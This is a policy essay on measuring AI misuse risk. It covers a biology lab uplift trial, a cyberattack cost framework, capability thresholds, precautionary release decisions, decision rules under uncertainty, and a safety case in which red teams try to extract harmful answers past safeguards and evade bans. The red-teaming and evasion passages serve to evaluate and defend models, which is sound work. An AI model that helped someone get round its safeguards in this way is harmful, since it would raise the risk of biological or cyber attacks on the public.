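The largest test of whether AI helps people do laboratory work is a randomised trial run by the non-profit Active Site. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the outcome of this trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had only ten participants.

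The participants attempted five tasks that represented stages in producing a virus, working in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The developers' safety classifiers were off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

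The AI group did somewhat better on secondary measures. In the core task that most people completed, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. This difference was just short of statistically significant, though it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

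Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation, so differences between models can't explain why AI made novices four times as accurate on computer tasks but had no clear effect on who finished the laboratory tasks. The participants' habits explain some of the difference. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more heavily did no better in the one task where the researchers could check. The models also made mistakes that an expert might have caught. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

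### What nine completions can show

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI had no effect. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the result depends heavily on a few individuals. If two more people in the AI group had finished and one fewer in the internet group, AI would have appeared to raise the completion rate by 48 per cent instead of lowering it by 21 per cent.

The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

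The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a difference that large, but far fewer people finished than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from about 7 to 12 per cent. It would have missed a tripling of the odds more than a quarter of the time. By a standard approximation, detecting a doubling four times out of five would take at least 300 people in each group.

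Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together to get more from the data. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

| Estimate | AI group compared with internet group | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks completed, as counted | 0.79 times | 0.24–2.62 |
| Core tasks completed, from the model | 1.32 times | 0.69–2.35 |
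| Success in a typical task, from the model | 1.42 times | 0.74–2.62 |

In the statistical model, the probability that AI helps at all with a typical task is about 86 per cent. The most useful result may be the upper limit, which makes an effect above 2.6 times unlikely for these AI models, users and tasks. That limit weakens some of the more dramatic claims about mid-2025 AI. But a real project can have more stages than the trial, and small gains can compound. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4 at each of four successive stages, it would nearly quadruple the chance of completing all four. If there were one further, nearly impossible stage where AI made no difference, the person would still almost certainly fail.

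Harder projects make the statistical problem worse. Suppose AI raised the share of novices who could finish one from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. Across a million novices, that would mean 4,000 more who could do it, but a group of 77 novices with AI would still have about a two-in-three chance of producing no successes. Counting intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, gives researchers more data, but they must assume that people who get further are more likely to finish.

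### Why the result is already old

The trial began in June 2025 with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available in August, about two weeks before the trial ended. No published laboratory trial of novices seems to have repeated the test with 2026 models.

Some evidence suggests that a repeat would go differently. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, including about which materials and method to use, and that the accuracy of such advice rose between the mid-2025 models and those of 2026. If bad advice was one of the things holding novices back, a better model would remove that obstacle even if their manual skills stayed the same.

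How much that would matter depends on the other obstacles. Many biologists emphasise tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the internet group succeeded at a core task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. However, the other two core tasks proved harder than the researchers had expected.

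The way people use AI has changed too. The participants mostly asked questions and then did the work themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that increasingly do some biological design work on their own and let experts test far more designs than before. A trial in which beginners consult a chatbot gives little information about either development.

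Even for 2025, the trial didn't estimate the worst case, as Hong and colleagues say. Participants worked alone, had only four hours of training in using AI, and weren't allowed to study at home. A determined attacker would face none of these limits. But an attacker would also have to obtain the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which the researchers supplied, and combine the tasks into one project, which participants were never asked to do. The trial could therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk.

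Such evidence is hard to keep up to date. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, puts its cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. The author suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers can apply to every model. Repeated trials could show how much a given rise in a benchmark score changes what people achieve in a laboratory, which is now largely a matter of expert opinion. They would still cover mainly novices. The author expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

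### Measuring the cost of a cyberattack

In cybersecurity, testers can often have an AI attempt an attack itself on a simulated network, so they rely less on guesses about how much its advice would help a person. They still have to judge what its successes mean for real attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) proposes measuring how much AI reduces the resources an attacker needs.

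Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, resembles the way statisticians measure inflation by pricing a basket of goods. They first chose seven common types of attack, drawing on more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks. They then used incident records and expert interviews to identify each attack's bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill. They selected tests for those stages, and they combine the results into a score for how much a model could change the time, effort or skill an attack takes.

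Bottlenecks matter because saving time elsewhere has little effect. Suppose an attack takes a skilled team 100 days, 70 of them on one stage. An AI that did everything else instantly would still leave 70 days of work. An AI that cut the slow stage by nine-tenths would leave 37. A benchmark that counted every stage equally could rate the first AI as more dangerous.

In a trial of the method, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges. The model is long out of date, but the pattern in its results is still instructive. It passed 40 per cent of the tests of avoiding detection but only about 6 per cent of the tests of exploiting software flaws. Most evaluations had concentrated on exploiting flaws, so they would have missed the area where the model was strongest.

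Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues accept that putting a cost on each stage of an attack is subjective. Their results for Gemini are also success rates on challenges, not measurements of how much time or money an attacker would save. A fixed basket based on last year's attacks would understate attackers' savings, because adaptive attackers will move towards whichever kind of attack AI has made cheapest, just as shoppers buy more of a product when its price falls. The researchers plan to keep updating their basket, but each update will come after attackers have moved.

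A fall in the cost of an attack is probably more useful to defenders than a benchmark score, because it shows which stage to make expensive again. It doesn't show how many more attacks to expect. If the cost halves, the number of attempts might double, or it might hardly change if money was never the obstacle. For common fraud, analysts can estimate the increase from what criminals did when their costs fell in the past. They have almost no comparable data for catastrophic attacks.

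### The people who would try

These methods can all give evidence of relative change. A trial can estimate how much more often people succeed with AI than without it, and a cost study can estimate how much less work an attack takes. Applying such a ratio to misuse requires assuming that attackers resemble the people in the study. A paid beginner may gain more or less from AI than a trained biologist who wants to cause harm.

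Participants in Active Site's trial attempted the tasks because they had volunteered and were paid, so even a much larger trial couldn't show how many people would attempt an attack. Random assignment isolates the effect of AI only on what happens after people start. Researchers can't randomly assign intentions or recruit a representative sample of would-be mass murderers. If AI also persuades some people that an attack has become feasible, or deters others who fear that a developer is watching, a trial will miss both effects.

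Observed use, the last of Goldstein and Sastry's stages, comes closest to this number. Developers can monitor their own services, journalists can investigate, and researchers can search databases of incidents. This works fairly well for cyberattacks, as Google's 12,000 cases show. But people planning an attack try to hide it, so the known cases may not be typical. A developer can't see why someone makes a request, and a student and an attacker may ask the same question. It also can't see what someone does with an openly available model on a private computer.

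For now, estimating risk from trial results depends on judgement. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a success rate five times higher in the AI group more than doubled the estimated risk.

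These figures would fit a simple assumption that novices of this kind account for 0.1 of the original 0.3 percentage points, and accidents and trained attackers for the rest. Multiplying the novices' share by five gives 0.5, and adding the other 0.2 gives 0.7. Under the same assumption, the risk would be 1.2 per cent if half of the AI group succeeded, close to the forecasters' median of 1.3. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, since medians can combine very different views. But turning a trial result into a risk requires an assumption of this sort, and the size of the novices' share depends mostly on how many of them would try.

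## How can release decisions be made without a probability?

A developer has to decide whether to release a finished model even if nobody knows how many people would use it to attempt an attack. Developers, regulators and researchers have proposed several ways to decide without a defensible probability. Most still depend on a judgement about likelihood, but they include it at a different point in the decision, where it is easier to make or easier to overlook.

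### Capability thresholds

The most widely used substitute is a capability threshold. The developer specifies in advance a task that a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with basic training make a known biological weapon, and the safeguards it will add if tests show that the model can do it. This method doesn't require estimating how many people would want that help.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compared this approach with setting a limit on risk itself. A risk threshold might state by how many percentage points a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They thought risk thresholds were better in principle because such limits refer directly to harm. A company could apply the same limit, in deaths or dollars, to cyber and biological risks, whereas separate capability thresholds might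 allow far more risk in one field than in the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

Their main reservation was that nobody could estimate the risks reliably. They also expected companies to produce low estimates if a release depended on them. A company could do this without lying, because the range of defensible estimates is so wide. One remedy they suggest is to ask different assessors about different stages of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to aim for a particular overall estimate.

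They therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk estimate should inform a decision but not determine it. If an estimate is above the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the release would not be blocked automatically.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median forecast of that chance rose by 0.4 percentage points if AI raised novices' success rate in the laboratory from 5 to 25 per cent. If risk rises in proportion, the regulator could set the capability threshold at a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent. A trial would need more than 400 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. The threshold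 also depends on forecasts of the risk that differed by a factor of 200. If AI's true effect on risk were ten times the median forecast, the threshold should have been a rise of half a percentage point in the success rate. A company that reports only that its model is "below the threshold" does not disclose any of this uncertainty.

Capability thresholds can also fail because of the tests. Caputo, Campos and colleagues point out in *Risk Tiers* (2025) that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that a model with uneven abilities may be dangerous in a way the test misses. Koessler and colleagues describe the opposite error, where a company may set its threshold too strictly because it asks only whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely that is.

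By June 2024, three frontier developers had published policies with capability thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found twelve such policies and scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe", with no way to measure them. The scores cover the written policies, not how the companies behave, and the criteria come from a framework that the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to develop. But anyone can check the finding about undefined limits by reading the policies.

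Companies have therefore mostly followed the second half of Koessler and colleagues' advice but not the first. Analysts have more numerical models of risk than they had in 2024, but SaferAI advises against using the exact figures from its own models in decisions. The case for letting risk estimates determine releases is only slightly stronger than it was then.

The latest proposal moves further from measuring risk. In December 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared capability limits and show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each one. It would base the limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories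 and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but a model that predicts text better is not necessarily more useful to an attacker. Koessler and colleagues thought that training compute, another general measure, was suitable only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine closely. Perplexity seems suited to the same purpose.

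### Acting before the evidence is complete

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under precautionary classification, the developer must add safeguards unless it can show that the model is safe without them. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60, and the developer knows only that the model would score between 50 and 70 with the best prompting. The developer adds safeguards, because the true score may be 70. If it instead had to prove danger before adding them, it would add none, because the true score may be 50.

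In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level above "High". On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met it. The company said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected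 systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

If OpenAI had waited for firm evidence before acting, it would have lost 25 days. This supports precaution, but a single case can't show how often precaution produces false alarms, and a developer that keeps its safeguards on may never learn whether it needed them.

False alarms are worth accepting when a miss would be much worse. If lacking a necessary safeguard is 50 times as bad as having an unnecessary one, the safeguard is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. The developer still needs a rough idea of how bad each mistake would be and how likely the safeguard is to be needed, but it doesn't need to know whether that chance is 10 or 60 per cent. The burden of safeguards is not trivial. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging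 Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

"Cannot rule out" is also a vague standard. No test can rule anything out completely, so the phrase could describe a 1 per cent doubt or a 40 per cent one. As models become too capable for the available tests, developers may be unable to rule out the "High" level for any new model. The label would then no longer distinguish between new models, and release decisions would depend on the next level up.

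Precaution is hardest to apply at that next level, where adequate safeguards may not exist. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel ones. A developer that already has safeguards for CB-1 loses little by assuming that a model has crossed it. But if it assumed that the model had crossed CB-2, it might have to withhold the model, so it has a strong incentive to demand better evidence first.

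Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models given their capabilities and safeguards. In these reports, the company has to argue that the risk is acceptable instead of just comparing a score with a threshold. But it can change its argument from one report to the next more easily than it could change a fixed limit.

By November, OpenAI had extended the burden of proof to earlier stages of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it is released to the public. The company also began to require safety cases, and says it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time. Withholding approval by default is a real change, but OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee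 "may" review and oversee its decisions. Stelling and colleagues criticize this sort of wording because outsiders can't tell what the company has promised.

### Bands, tiers and safety margins

Specialists who can't agree on a probability may still agree on its order of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) sort likelihood and harm into bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten. Two people who estimate a yearly chance at one in 300 and one in 700 can both choose the band from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Ziosi and colleagues cite the Wisakanto paper as an attempt to adapt nuclear and aviation methods to AI.

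Bands hide less uncertainty than a single figure, but they are coarse. If the yearly likelihood is between one in 1,000 and one in 100 and the harm is between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, the expected toll is anywhere from 1 to 100 deaths a year. Many risks in a tolerable band can also add up to an intolerable total. A hundred scenarios, each with a yearly chance of one in 10,000, have a combined chance of about one in 100. Regulators of American rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gases and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is harder to get round by splitting up a risk.

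A tier system links each level of risk to a response chosen in advance. Caputo and colleagues, reporting on a meeting of experts at Oxford, recommend basing the tiers on numerical estimates of likelihood and severity where possible. Where the estimates would be too uncertain, they recommend using scenarios. A system then falls in the top tier if a chosen disaster could happen in full, and in a lower tier if only part of it could. They recommend capability tests only as a last resort. They think cybersecurity is suited to numerical estimates because small incidents should come before large ones, but tiers for catastrophic misuse would mostly be based on scenarios or capability tests.

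Older industries often handle imprecise estimates by setting two limits far apart. British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An estimate wrong by a factor of three will often fall in the same region as the true value, so the error won't change the decision.

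Copying these limits for AI would not settle what is acceptable, because they differ by industry and country. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly chances from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators are also especially averse to large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

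Limits on total risk would also block almost every release. British regulators consider the risk from transporting dangerous substances unacceptable if the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people is above one in 10,000. The median forecast for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3 per cent a year. That is 30 times the British limit, for a much larger disaster, and most of the risk may have nothing to do with AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to limit the increase in risk that a model causes, measured in percentage points.

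The regulator must then choose a baseline for measuring the increase. If the rule allows each release to add 0.01 percentage points to the risk from models already on the market, 50 releases could together add half a percentage point without anyone breaking it. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before a certain date, avoids this drift but becomes harder to estimate as time passes.

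The EU code of practice combines tiers with a safety margin. Companies must define in advance what risk they will accept, using tiers based on measurable capabilities, with at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. Whatever form their estimates take, they must leave a margin in case the model improves after testing, the assessment is wrong, or users get round the safeguards. A company may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable with that margin included.

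If better tools typically add 10 points to a model's score in the six months after release, a developer with a danger threshold of 60 should act at 50. This kind of margin is fairly easy to justify because developers can measure how much earlier models improved. They have no such measurements to support a margin for the number of people who might attempt an attack. The code lets developers decide how large the margin should be.

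### Stories and underwriters

A developer can only test or rank dangers that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, proposes a way to identify more of them. An agency writes a detailed story about one catastrophe, including the people involved, what they do and the points where events could have gone differently. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate how likely such an event is in a given period and how much damage it would cause. The agency adds their figures to estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the story and the results, and starts on another story.

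The underlying loss model is common in insurance. If $N(t)$ catastrophes happen in $t$ years and the $i$-th causes a loss $Z_i$, the total loss is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Suppose catastrophes of one type arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and each causes an average loss $\xi$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected loss is then $\lambda\xi$ a year, and its variance is $\lambda(\sigma^2 + \xi^2)$. Three invented stories show why both figures matter:

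| Invented story | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regional power cut | 1 in 200 | $4 billion | $20 million |
| An attack on several ports | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| A worldwide epidemic | 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |

The epidemic contributes only an eighth of the expected total loss of $80 million a year, but about 80 per cent of the variance if the size of each loss is fixed. An analyst who overlooked the epidemic would slightly underestimate the average loss and badly underestimate how widely losses could vary.

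Carpenter and colleagues want different people to write the stories and estimate the probabilities. A writer's job is to imagine something terrible, and an underwriter who had no part in the story can more easily say that it is very unlikely. This separation matters because added detail makes a story more convincing, even though it can only lower the probability of the exact event. The American exercise about a radiological bomb specifies the street corner in Atlanta and the hour of the explosion. The chance of that exact event is practically zero, so an underwriter has to judge the wider class of attacks it represents. Someone must also make sure that the classes don't overlap, or the total will count some attacks twice.

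The paper offers a mathematical argument that speculation improves risk estimates. An analyst who notices only a fraction $\pi$ of the imagined risk will underestimate the expected loss by $(1-\pi)\lambda\xi$. However, this error is measured against the underwriters' own estimates of $\lambda$ and $\xi$, not the true values. The result therefore shows that leaving out scenarios lowers the total, but not that including them brings it closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues do allow for random errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, and they consider the case where underwriters are too anxious. An analyst who ignored the story could then make the better decision.

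They also acknowledge that attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new method, that one disaster may set off others, and that writers may favour dramatic or familiar events. Attackers could also learn from published stories. The stories may be most useful without probabilities attached, because a detailed account can show where someone could have stopped the attack.

If insurers sold cover against these events, their prices would provide evidence that a survey can't, because an insurer loses money when its price is too low. Suppose an insurer charges $2 million a year for a policy that pays $100 million if a certain attack happens. If it expects at least to break even, it must think the yearly chance is no more than 2 per cent. Its estimate is probably lower, because the premium also covers expenses, profit and a charge for uncertainty. Differences between prices may be more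 informative than the prices themselves. An insurer that charges a third less when a developer adds a particular safeguard is risking its own money on the safeguard working.

Insurance prices would be least informative about the worst catastrophes. A policy that pays at most $100 million costs the insurer the same whether the damage is $100 million or $1 trillion. The policy may also cover only losses for which the developer is legally liable, and an insurer that expects the government to step in has little reason to study losses it won't have to pay. Experience wouldn't correct a bad price quickly either, because an insurer could undercharge for a one-in-100-year disaster for decades and make a profit every year.

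### One release, three decision rules

If specialists can agree only on a wide range of probabilities, a developer can still adopt a rule for choosing within it. Suppose a developer can release a model to everyone, release it only to vetted customers, or withhold it for a year. The figures in this example are invented. General release would bring society $3 billion in benefits over the year, and limited release would bring $0.8 billion. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Specialists estimate the chance of general release causing a catastrophe at between one in a million and one in 100, and limited release would reduce that chance by 90%.

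If the chance is one in 1,000, general release causes an expected loss of $1 billion, which leaves a net benefit of $2 billion. The table gives the net benefit of each option, in billions of dollars, at five points in the range:

| Chance of catastrophe from general release | General release | Limited release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
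| 1 in 10,000 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | −7.0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Under the worst-case rule, which Brown and Cox called robust optimization when they applied it to defences, the developer chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. If $u(a,p)$ is the net benefit of option $a$ when the chance is $p$, the developer solves

$$\max_a \; \min_p \; u(a,p)$$

The worst results are −7.0, −0.2 and 0, so the developer withholds the model.

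Minimax regret compares each option with what would have been best if the developer had known the true chance. The shortfall is the regret, and the developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_a \; \max_p \; \left[ \max_b u(b,p) - u(a,p) \right]$$

If the chance is one in a million, withholding the model gives up $3.0 billion and limited release gives up $2.2 billion. If the chance is one in 100, general release is $7.0 billion worse than withholding. The largest regrets are therefore $7.0 billion for general release, $2.2 billion for limited release and $3.0 billion for withholding, so the developer chooses limited release, whose largest regret is smallest.

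A third approach is to choose a robust option, meaning one that does acceptably well over as much of the range as possible. Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed such methods for decisions about water supplies and climate. Suppose an option is acceptable at a given chance if it falls less than $1 billion short of the best option at that chance. General release passes at four of the five chances, while each of the other options passes only when the chance is one in 100, so under this test the developer releases the model to everyone.

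| | General release | Limited release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result | −7.0 | −0.2 | **0** |
| Largest regret | 7.0 | **2.2** | 3.0 |
| Chances at which it is acceptable | **4 of 5** | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The same evidence therefore supports all three options. Each rule works without a probability but depends on something else the developer has to choose.

Under the worst-case rule, the decision depends on the ends of the range. If the highest chance were one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the worst results would be 2.0, 0.7 and 0, and the developer would release the model to everyone. So the most pessimistic specialist on the panel could determine the decision alone.

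Minimax regret depends on which options are available, including those that nobody chooses. Suppose the developer could also withhold the model and pay for emergency preparations against AI-assisted attacks in general. This would produce a net gain of $4 billion if the chance were one in 100, and a net loss of $2 billion otherwise. The largest regret would now be $4.2 billion for limited release, $4.0 billion for withholding alone and $5.0 billion for the new option. This addition would make the developer switch from limited release to withholding alone, even though it wouldn't choose the new option.

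The result of the robustness test depends on which chances the analyst picks from the range. The five chances in the table rise by factors of ten, so four of them are at or below one in 1,000. If the analyst instead tested chances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 per cent, general release would be acceptable at only one of the five, withholding at four and limited release at all five. Counting points in a range gives each point equal weight, which is much like assigning the points equal probabilities.

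A sceptic could reasonably refuse to choose between the rules on these results alone. The points at which the best option changes are more useful. General release is best if its chance of causing a catastrophe is below about one in 400, limited release is best between there and one in 125, and withholding is best above that. To choose between general and limited release, the specialists don't have to agree on a figure between one in a million and one in 100, only on which side of one in 400 the chance falls. The developer can then test the assumptions that would move the chance across that threshold.

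Some writers want to give the worst outcomes extra weight while still considering the others. The legal scholar Kolt recommends this for cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation, arguing that lawmakers tend to neglect rare disasters. Carpenter and colleagues warn against taking this too far. They argue that imagining the end of the world shouldn't automatically lead to the strictest possible rule, and that an exercise that includes the worst case should also include humanity's likely response to it.

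### The costs of caution

Critics of precaution usually object that it has dangers of its own. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. A withheld model can't help a hospital find flaws in its computers or a laboratory develop a vaccine.

The invented example gave withholding a value of zero in every row, which assumes that it does no harm. Suppose instead that, in the worst case, defenders who lacked the model would suffer an extra $0.5 billion in damage. The worst results would then be −7.0, −0.2 and −0.5, and even the worst-case rule would favour limited release. An analysis that counts the harms of release but not those of delay is biased towards withholding. Caputo and colleagues agree that companies should consider benefits alongside risks, but think benefits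 are still too hard to measure for a reliable comparison.

Defenders of precaution can reply that wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. A developer can release a withheld model later, but it can't undo an epidemic or recall a model that people have already downloaded. Koessler and colleagues recommend larger safety margins for more severe and irreversible harms. This argument is strong for short delays and for models whose benefits are mostly commercial. It is weaker if the delay holds up a treatment and people die waiting for it, because those deaths are irreversible too.

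If a rival releases an equally capable model, a developer that holds back gives up the benefits and removes little of the risk. OpenAI says it paused training despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants shared standards partly for this reason. But every company can use a rival's expected behaviour as an excuse to release a model. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include competitors' future models in their risk estimates, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

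Delay is easiest to defend when it will produce information. In the example, waiting three months before a general release would give up at most $0.75 billion, a quarter of the year's benefits. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is either negligible or one in 100, and tests during those months would show which. Waiting is then worthwhile if the developer thinks there is at least about a one in ten chance that the higher figure is right. If no test could settle the question in that time, the developer would face the same decision, and the same argument for waiting, three months later.

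## Can the strength of safeguards be measured instead?

Tests can measure how much work it takes to misuse a protected model, even though they can't count would-be attackers. Testing laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by attacking them with tools and timing how long the door holds. They can repeat the test on every new design without knowing how many burglars there are.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, apply this idea from the first test to the release decision. The team includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the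 developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help an attacker. If the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low, and Clymer and colleagues give a worked example of this second kind.

### From effort to expected harm

The hypothetical developer claims that its protected AI assistant does not raise expected harm, such as deaths per year, by more than a set threshold. The argument covers people acting alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who follow one route to causing harm. Experts must separately judge that the assistant doesn't add much risk in any other way.

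The experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the help such a person would need. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the answer would be without safeguards. It then plots each tester's fulfilled requests against the time spent. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them keep their accounts, so that they can spend more time looking for weaknesses. For each of these bans, it adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate red team has measured.

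An "uplift model" turns these times into expected harm. If attackers make $a$ attempts a year, each success does harm $D$, $f(t)$ is the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$, the risk is

$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

In this model, safeguards work only by slowing the attacker down. Suppose an attacker would make $Q$ requests a day to an unprotected assistant, and getting answers to $r$ requests from the protected one takes an extra $E(r)$ days. Progress that would have taken $r/Q$ days now takes $r/Q + E(r)$ days:

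$$p_{\text{protected}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk with no assistant.

In an invented example, each day's requests cost the attacker two more days of evasion, so everything takes three times as long:

| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
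|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 9 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

With five attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the expected toll is 5 deaths a year without AI, 140 with the unprotected assistant and 35 with the protected one. The safeguards therefore cut the added risk from 135 deaths a year to 30, or by 78 per cent.

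Red-teaming supplies only one of the inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get round the safeguards | Red-team measurements, which experts adjust for illegal methods |
| Success with the unprotected assistant, and requests per day | Expert judgement based on capability tests |
| Success without AI | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers persist | Expert judgement |
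| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Harm per success | Expert judgement |

The estimate of added deaths therefore still depends on the unknown base rate. If there were 50 attempts a year instead of five, the protected assistant would add 300 deaths, not 30. The 78 per cent cut would not change, because it is a ratio. In this example, the cut depends only a little on how long attackers persist, and would be 67 per cent if all of them persisted for nine months. Red-teaming is therefore much better evidence of how much the safeguards reduce the added risk than of whether the remaining risk is below a threshold.

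Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make them conservative. One is that the number of attempts is fixed, although news of an easy way round the safeguards might attract more people. Another is that attempts are independent, but if one attacker publishes a method, every other attacker's work gets easier.

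### Responding after release

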